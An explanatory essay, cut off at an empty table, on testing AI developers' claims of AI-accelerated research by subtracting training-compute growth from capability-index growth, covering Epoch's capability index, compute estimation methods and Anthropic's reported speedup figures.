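# Testing Claims of AI Research Speedup Against Capability Gains That Training Compute Does Not Explain

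## The residual test and the claims it checks

AI developers now use their own models to build the next ones. At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and the companies report that this speeds up their research. The size of the speedup matters because a large one could compound, with better models doing more of the research that produces still better models.

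Most of the evidence comes from the developers, in the form of code counts, staff surveys and executives' statements, and outsiders can seldom check it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share even the trend in their pretraining loss, a basic measure of how well a model predicts text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got deep access to Anthropic's data in 2026, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as the opening note to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

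The residual test is a check that does not rest on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. It has three steps:

1. Measure how fast the developer's models are gaining in capability.
2. Subtract the gain that growth in training compute would have produced by itself.
3. Compare the remainder with what the developer's claim predicts.

If AI has doubled the speed of research, better methods should be arriving about twice as fast, and the capability gains that training compute does not explain should have grown to match. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics, one of which is similar to this test. It tracks how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. They expect a real AI speedup of research to produce a large and sustained improvement in that number.

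### The terms, with an example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Research compute is the computing power a developer spends on experiments, rather than on training its final models or serving customers. The test subtracts only training compute, so other gains are counted in the remainder. For example, a developer that doubles its budget for experiments may find better methods sooner without any help from AI, and the remainder will include that gain.

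Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, given the algorithms, data and training methods available at the time. The research group Epoch AI defines progress in software efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, so if better software cuts that compute to a third, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a base year. It is the amount of compute the developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with base-year methods.

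Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. The usual unit there is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

The residual is the yearly growth in effective compute that growth in training compute does not explain. If the measurements are right, it equals the last term.

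Suppose a developer trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next, so training compute grows fourfold, or 0.6 OOM. Matching the new model's capability with the old methods would have taken forty times the first year's compute, a gain of 1.6 OOM. The residual is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 OOM a year, so software efficiency rose tenfold. Tenfold a year is also Epoch AI's best guess for the field, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The developer then announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research. The next year's residual should be near 2.0 OOM. If it is 1.1, the claim is too high, the measurements are off, or something else slowed down.

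Both inputs are estimates, and an error in either causes an error of the same size in the residual. If the second model had actually taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the true residual would have been 1.3 OOM instead of 1.0. The test also uses a different baseline from the claim. A claimed speedup compares research with AI to research without it at the same moment, while the test compares this year with earlier years. If good ideas have become harder to find, the residual could stay flat despite a real speedup.

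### Solow's residual

The arithmetic comes from economics. In 1957 Robert Solow published *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, which asked how much of the growth in American output per hour worked came from giving workers more machinery. Solow wrote output as A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A stands for anything that raises output from the same inputs. The growth of A then follows by subtraction:

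growth of A = growth of output per hour − (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed about an eighth of the increase to capital and the other seven-eighths to A, which he called technical change.

Solow acknowledged that the name was more specific than what the subtraction measured. The term covered any shift in the relation between inputs and output, including one caused by a better-educated workforce. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder the year before, called it a measure of our ignorance. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that most of it would disappear once economists measured capital and labour properly, and a long debate followed over how much would.

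In the AI version, training compute replaces capital. The calculation needs no income share because effective compute is already measured in units of compute. But capability has no natural unit such as dollars, so someone must first work out how much compute would produce a given gain in test scores. The old warning about Solow's residual applies here too. A rise in the residual shows that something other than training compute improved faster, but it does not show that AI caused the improvement. Solow's residual included better schooling, and this one includes better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the measured software gains.

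### Four kinds of speedup claim

Developers use "faster" for several different things, and a number that would be modest for one of them is extraordinary for another.

| Claim | What it compares | What it predicts for the residual |
|---|---|---|
| More code | Code per engineer now and in an earlier period | No definite amount |
| Labour speedup | How many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it | A rise smaller than the claimed factor, because experiments also need research compute |
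| Research speedup | How fast software efficiency improves with AI and without it | A rise by the claimed factor, other things equal |
| Faster capability progress overall | Growth in effective compute now and in an earlier period | A rise larger than the claimed factor, if training compute keeps its old pace |

The last row is the least intuitive. In the example above, doubling the speed of research raises total growth from 1.6 to 2.6 OOM a year, a factor of only about 1.6. Doubling total growth to 3.2 OOM a year would require a residual of 2.6.

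Anthropic's most quoted figures for 2026 come from a count of merged code and a staff survey. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same piece gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so the increase cannot be exactly eightfold from both baselines, though the difference is probably slight.

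The figure measures the volume of code. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code reflect quantity and not quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. Nobody was going to spend those four years, so they don't count as time saved on research. Writing code is also only part of the work. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue. An eightfold rise in code is good evidence of a large change in how engineers work, but we can't reliably infer from it how much sooner the next improvement in training methods will arrive.

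Figures for the share of work that AI does have the same weakness. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. It also found that people could not keep up with the output, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An hour of agent work that nobody has time to read is worth less than an hour of a colleague's work.

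The survey comes closer to a claim about labour. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. That last condition sensibly excludes most of the work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. But the figure is still a self-estimate of personal output, and people are bad at those. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic cites METR's research on this point and expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

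It is also unclear what "four times" would mean if it were accurate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates three readings:

- Every employee does everything four times faster, meetings and thinking included.
- The company has four times as many employees of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

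Only the first reading is a labour speedup as the table defines it. Quadrupling the staff speeds up work much less, because people working side by side have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. The third reading is also weaker, because last week's tasks were chosen with AI at hand and so lean towards what AI does well. The post's author put the labour speedup from Mythos Preview at roughly 1.55, with low confidence, and would have radically shortened their forecasts of AI progress had they learned it was 4. By the same reckoning, a labour speedup of 4 would make AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. The gap between 1.55 and 4 is mostly a disagreement over what happened inside one company in one month, and a survey median does little to resolve it.

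The reported numbers have risen since. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about twelvefold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, is mainly concerned with the fourth kind of claim, the overall pace of capability progress. Anthropic's safety policy uses the same measure. The company counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated once capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not something else, such as a surge in compute. Because this kind of claim concerns overall progress, it is the easiest to compare with public capability scores, but it is also the weakest evidence about causes until the contribution of compute is subtracted.

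### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A developer has reasons to appear to be making rapid progress. Investors pay for a lead that seems to be widening, and able researchers want to work where the tools are best. Anthropic also sells the coding agent that its engineers use, so their output helps advertise it. Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer strong results on tests of AI research ability for marketing and recruiting, and to leave out weak ones or report them selectively. Evidence of acceleration can also support a political argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down because, he argues, AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI.

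Developers' reasons to understate AI speedup are less obvious than their reasons to overstate it, but may be just as strong. Crossing a threshold in a safety policy brings extra obligations and outside attention. Chan and colleagues note that results showing AI working better alone than with people could stir public fear about jobs or an uncontrollable acceleration. Such incentives can lead to understatement without anyone lying. Early in 2026, Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability respondents could choose on the key question was "<50%", and the heading above it referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the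 Anthropic Risk Report* objected that all of this could make the model look less capable, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up. It recommended, among other things, that Anthropic report algorithmic efficiency over time, which is the quantity the residual test is meant to estimate.

Wording can also obscure how close an estimate is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both "not yet 2" and "about 2" fairly describe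 1.97, but the second is much more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a threshold at two is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reports. A prospective shareholder could take that as a sign of a growing lead, and a regulator could take it as a reason to step in. Anthropic could therefore have motives to overstate or understate its speedup, and an outsider can't safely infer from them whether the true figure is higher or lower than claimed. So the test has to detect both a residual that is too small for the claim and one that is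 too large.

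## Measuring the two inputs: capability scores and training compute

An outsider running the test needs a capability score for each of a developer's models and an estimate of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI publishes scores for most leading models, with error bars. Developers of closed models seldom publish compute figures, so most of the available figures are guesses.

No single benchmark can supply the capability scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored as a percentage. Models often go from low scores to nearly perfect ones within a year or two, and after that the benchmark can't distinguish between them. Hard benchmarks can't distinguish between weak models. GPT-2 and the first GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues,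 2025) addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Its authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. One formula then predicts every score:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

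The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep when all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability. A mixture of easy and very hard questions gives a shallow slope.

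Examiners use a similar technique, Item Response Theory, to compare candidates who sat different exams, but it works on individual questions. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because many published results include only averages. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though the questions would be the same.

The scores came from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up and took other results from outside sources, where prompts and tools often differed between models. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. The missing scores are not a problem as long as enough models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks. If one group of models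 had been tested only on easy benchmarks and another only on hard ones, the method could not compare the two groups because nothing would connect their scores.

The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It uses neither release dates nor training compute. This matters for the residual test, because a scale that already assumed more compute means more capability couldn't be used to measure how much of the capability came from something else.

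The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the differences between them stay the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Two fits on slightly different data could therefore give the same model very different numbers. Ho and colleagues prevent this by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Another benchmark would have worked as well, provided every fit used the same one.

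### An example by hand

With those values, predicted scores are easiest to calculate for WinoGrande. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁶⁰), or 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year over the period the paper covers (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so this ten-point difference on WinoGrande represents nearly two years of progress at the frontier.

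The calculation also runs backwards, from a score to a capability:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose a new model scores 80% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4. Its estimated capability is 2.0 + 1.386 / 4 = 2.35. On a harder benchmark, with difficulty 2.6 and slope 2, the model scores 40%, which gives 2.6 − 0.405 / 2 = 2.40. The two estimates differ slightly, and the fitted value is one that matches both scores about equally well. Either estimate would place the model between OpenAI's o3-mini (2.29) and o4-mini (2.47).

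Real benchmarks disagree more than that. The formula explains 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of its errors are consistent. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found that a second number would capture much of what the first one misses. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This complicates a test aimed at Anthropic, because adding coding benchmarks to the index would raise Claude's scores. If coding tests make up a growing share of the index over the years, Claude will also appear to improve faster.

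### The public index and Anthropic's version of it

Epoch AI maintains a running version of the scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the paper's scale those two models are 0.84 units apart, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 (released by Anthropic on 9 November 2026) at a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Progress has therefore been faster since GPT-5 was released in August 2025, with the record rising 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

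The error bars are wide compared with that pace. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in late 2025, scores 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of about seven points equals more than four months of progress. The intervals are much wider for older models. GPT-4's interval is 114.6 to 132.7, and the interval for Meta's small LLaMA-7B is 66 to 101. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, so any uncertainty about how they compare appears in the other models' intervals.

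These intervals date from before November 2026, when Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed how Epoch calculates the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was meant to give better uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and uses the observed scores to work out which combinations are likely. From those combinations, Epoch can estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. Two separate error bars aren't enough to calculate these probabilities properly, because models that took the same tests tend to share errors. A residual test could use the same combinations to estimate the probability that growth has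 doubled. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so trends estimated under the old method should still roughly hold.

Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which it introduced in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on that model's documentation, describes AECI as following Ho and colleagues' method with a mix of internal and external benchmarks. This lets Anthropic score unreleased models on tests that outsiders do not have. But outsiders cannot refit the index without the internal results, and the more weight those results carry, the less public data there is to check the scores against.

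机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article about model capabilities, lists AECI scores for many models, some of which also have public ECI scores. The public ECI score for Fable 5.1 comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Public ECI | AECI | AECI minus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |
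| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 137 | about 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 140.5 | −1.1 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 149 | +2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 174.6 | +8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 179.4 | +5.4 |

The two indexes agree closely up to early 2025, but a gap opened between 2025 and 2026. This affects growth rates, which a constant gap would not. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's models gained 36 points on the public index and 44.6 on AECI, about a quarter more. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, they gained more on the public index (8 points) than on AECI (4.8). The public column mixes three editions of the index, which may explain a point or two of the difference. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the two companies' AECI scores are not quite comparable.

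The main feature of AECI, the acceleration in Anthropic's models from late 2025, does not seem to depend on Anthropic's private tests. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in late 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), that the acceleration is also visible in the public index, although the data there are sparse and noisy.

### Models that outgrow the tests

Capability scores are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for a claim about recent speedup, because a few lucky answers near the top of a benchmark's range raise the estimate as much as a real improvement. Under the formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 4, going from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.01 units, or a quarter of an ECI point, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.18 units, or about four ECI points.

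Mistakes in the benchmarks make this worse. If 3% of the questions have wrong answers in the marking key, a flawless model scores 97%, and so does any more capable model. The formula would put them all at the same capability, 0.87 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Perfect scores cause a different problem. The curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI has to clip these scores to some value just below 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of value affects the results. On the benchmark with slope 4, clipping at 99% implies a capability 1.15 units above the difficulty, and clipping at 99.9% implies 1.73. The difference is 14 ECI points, though the full index would move much less because it combines many benchmarks.

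Adding harder benchmarks helps, but with a delay. Almost every model does badly on a hard benchmark when it is new, so there is little information about where its midpoint lies. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Older benchmarks don't solve this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index keeps tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande so that it can cover early models, but the best current models score near the top on all of them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the same difficulty at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, saying that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

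A score also depends on how much computing power the tester lets the model use on a task, which most evaluations limit. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that running frontier models with much higher limits changed both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A developer that gives its newest model a higher limit than its older ones will show a gain that training compute does not explain. Comparing models over time therefore requires knowing the limit each one had.

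### Straight on one scale, bent on another

A speedup claim is usually a claim that a trend has bent upwards, and whether it has depends partly on the units. The table below shows a hypothetical series of models that starts at GPT-4's capability and gains 0.55 units every year. The last column uses a conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

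| Year | Capability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 89.6% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 93.7% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 96.3% | 28 hours |

Progress is steady on the capability scale, slows down on WinoGrande and accelerates when measured in hours of work. All three columns describe the same models and rank them in the same order, so someone could report an acceleration by choosing hours or a slowdown by choosing WinoGrande.

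In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase, measured by log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. ECI did not speed up nearly as much, as 机器之心 notes in its account of METR's analysis. Part of the difference is that log-perplexity measures only the first stage of training, while ECI measures the finished model. But even two perfect measures of the same ability could show different amounts of acceleration if they used different scales.

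The S-shaped curve is a choice of scale. Ho and colleagues used it because benchmark scores tend to rise along such a curve with time and compute. A curve with a longer tail would stretch the top of the scale and make recent progress look faster. A sensible criterion for the residual test is that equal steps in capability should correspond to equal multiples of training compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is the best reason to treat an ECI point as the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Most of that evidence comes from models well below today's frontier.

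### Counting the operations

Epoch AI has noted that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models than for open ones, especially for recent models. There are two standard ways to estimate them. The first works from the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only these active parameters.

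The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is often around 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta disclosed enough about its open model Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ = 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 38% to 43% of their peak speed of about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second. The second method therefore gives between 4.2×10²⁵ and 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP, 10% to 25% higher. Some of the chip time probably went on work that the token count leaves out. Even with nearly full disclosure, the two estimates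 differ by enough to matter slightly in a one-year comparison.

Suppose that Meta had published nothing, and that an outsider's guess could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way for parameters and 2 either way for tokens. In the worst case, both errors go in the same direction, and the estimate could be as low as 1.3×10²⁵ or as high as 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. If the errors are independent, they partly offset each other. They are 0.18 and 0.30 OOM, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.35 OOM, a factor of about 2.2 either way. For a developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year, that error would equal more than half a year's growth.

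The errors are often not independent, however. Outsiders commonly guess a model's size and then assume that the developer used a certain number of tokens per parameter. The compute estimate then depends on the square of the size, so a model that is really half as big needs a quarter of the compute. Hardware estimates can also go wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so confusing the two puts the estimate off by about a factor of two.

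### What belongs in the count

Two analysts with complete access to a developer's records could still report different totals, because they would have to decide where training begins and ends. The main items in dispute are these:

- Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The model writes long attempts before it learns anything from them, and an estimate based on pretraining tokens misses all of this.
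- Synthetic data. If other models wrote part of the training text, someone paid for the compute to run them, but it was not spent on the model in question.
- The teacher in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If the teacher took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student 5×10²⁵, counting both gives seven times as much as counting the student alone.
- Failed and repeated runs. Chip-hours usually include the time that a developer lost to crashes and restarts, while the token formula does not. A large run that the developer abandoned altogether is closer to an experiment, and so to research compute.
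- Earlier training that a new model inherits. Some recent models may be older ones that the developer trained for longer, and the count should then include the original run.

Any compute the count omits ends up in the residual. This does little harm if the omitted share stays the same from year to year. But suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute one year and half of it the next. An analyst who counts only pretraining will miss almost a doubling of compute, or 0.3 OOM, and will attribute the resulting capability gain to better software. A switch to distillation can have a larger effect. If the developer replaces a flagship trained from scratch with a distilled one, its training compute may appear to fall while its capability scores rise. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates for this reason.

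### How far public estimates can miss

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, so a narrow definition of training does not seem to explain why they are low. It is less clear whether they also include synthetic data and teacher models.

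Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates, replied in the same thread with a revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, which by the formula comes to 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP. The new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7.3×10²⁵ FLOP. Together these changes, which each seem modest given how little Anthropic has published about the models, cut the estimate to about a quarter. Nesov also dropped the assumption that Anthropic had trained the models in 8-bit arithmetic.

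The training compute of Mythos Preview is harder to estimate. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, outsiders guessed that it had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because that figure fit the long-run trend in training compute. Kaplan's statement does not contradict this, since it covers "most" of the models from 2026, and Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models may be among the exceptions. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the size of Mythos Preview from the memory of the chips that Anthropic was likely to run it on, and got perhaps 800 billion active parameters, with 1.2 trillion as the upper end. Training a model of the larger size on 120 tokens per parameter would take 1.0×10²⁷ FLOP, and training one of the smaller size on 60 would take 2.3×10²⁶. The original guess could therefore be right or more than four times too high.

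Anthropic had a reason to publicise the low figures. California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, and Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心. Leading models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP support that argument. A table of compute by model would be far more useful to an outside analyst than a ceiling that applies to "most" of them, though Anthropic's motive is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

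### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to algorithmic progress fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability. That may well be true, but it does not follow from low compute, because the residual depends on how fast training compute grows, and a developer that uses little compute can still increase it quickly.

For the same reason, an estimate can be badly wrong and still give the right answer. If an analyst overestimates every model's compute by the same factor, the factor drops out when one year is divided by another. On a logarithmic scale:

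estimated growth = true growth + change in the logarithm of the error factor

Suppose a developer's training compute really rises from 2×10²⁵ to 6×10²⁵ FLOP in a year, while effective compute rises by 1.6 OOM.

| Estimate of training compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth (OOM) | Residual (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2×10²⁵ | 6×10²⁵ | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| Four times too high in both years | 8×10²⁵ | 2.4×10²⁶ | 0.48 | 1.12 |
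| Correct, then four times too high | 2×10²⁵ | 2.4×10²⁶ | 1.08 | 0.52 |

The second analyst gets the residual right despite having the wrong figure for every model. The third has the correct figure for the first year but still gets less than half the true residual. This kind of error matters less over a longer period, since the same 0.6 OOM spread over three years would change the yearly figure by only 0.2 OOM. But claims of AI speedup are about the last year or so, and a three-year average would obscure the change that the test is meant to detect.

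Kaplan's remark that public estimates for Claude were "typically" too high fits either kind of error. Nesov's revision suggests that at least part of the error is recent, because Nesov had assumed 8-bit arithmetic, a new practice that nobody would have assumed for Anthropic's early models. If such recent errors are common, outsiders have been overestimating the growth in Anthropic's training compute and underestimating its residual, which makes the company's claims of speedup look weaker than they are. Leaving out reinforcement learning while its share of compute is rising has the opposite effect. The two errors could offset each other, but nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether they do.

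## Separating software gains from compute gains

Besides a capability score and a compute estimate for each model, an analyst needs to estimate how many index points ten times more training compute adds. There is little public data for estimating this number, and small errors in it cause large errors in the residual, which is the capability gain that compute does not explain.

### The formula

The usual assumption is that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

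C = a + b × log₁₀(training compute × software efficiency)

Here C is the model's score on the capability index and a is a constant. The slope b is the number of points a developer gains from ten times more training compute with the same software. Ten times better software with the same compute also gains b points. Growth over one year is then:

growth of C = b × (OOM growth of training compute + OOM growth of software efficiency)

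Solving for software efficiency gives the residual:

residual = (yearly growth of C) / b − (yearly OOM growth of training compute)

The constant a has dropped out, so the location of the index's zero does not matter. The size of a point does not matter either, provided that b and the growth of C come from the same index. An analyst using AECI therefore needs a value of b estimated from AECI scores.

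### A worked baseline

The following round numbers will serve as an example here and in later sections:

- The index rises 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI measured a slightly slower rise, 14 points a year, for the best public models after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.
- Training compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.60 OOM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold for notable models.
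- Software efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 0.78 OOM, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

Effective compute therefore grows by 1.38 OOM a year, and b is 15.5 / 1.38, or about 11.2 points per OOM. Extra compute accounts for about 6.8 of the 15.5 points gained each year, and better software accounts for about 8.7. Software's share is therefore 56%, slightly below the informal guess of 60% to 80% in *My picture of the present in AI*.

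This value of b is only for illustration. It comes from assuming that software efficiency grows sixfold, so putting it back into the formula returns sixfold whatever the true growth is. A real test needs a value of b estimated without assuming a rate of software progress.

### Why the residual moves more than the index

Suppose the index starts to rise 1.9 times as fast while training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. The index then gains 29.5 points a year, which at 11.2 points per OOM is 2.62 OOM of effective compute. Subtracting 0.60 OOM for training compute leaves a residual of 2.02 OOM, compared with 0.78 before. The residual is now 2.6 times as large, although the index is rising only 1.9 times as fast.

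The residual rises more because compute's contribution has stayed the same, so software has to account for the whole increase. As long as compute growth is unchanged:

rise in the residual = 1 + (slope ratio − 1) / software's share of the earlier growth

The slope ratio is the index's growth rate after a chosen date divided by its growth rate before. With a slope ratio of 1.9 and a software share of 56%, the formula gives 1 + 0.9 / 0.56 = 2.6. The formula magnifies slowdowns and errors in the same way. If index growth fell to 44% of its old rate, the residual would be zero.

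If compute alone explained the speedup, software would still supply 0.78 OOM a year, and training compute would have to supply the other 1.84 by growing about 70-fold a year instead of fourfold. A developer that trained its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year would need 7×10²⁶ FLOP the next.

The example is close to a real case. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Under the baseline, those slope ratios imply the following:

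| Slope ratio | Rise in the residual if compute growth is unchanged | Yearly compute growth needed to explain it without faster software progress |
|---|---|---|
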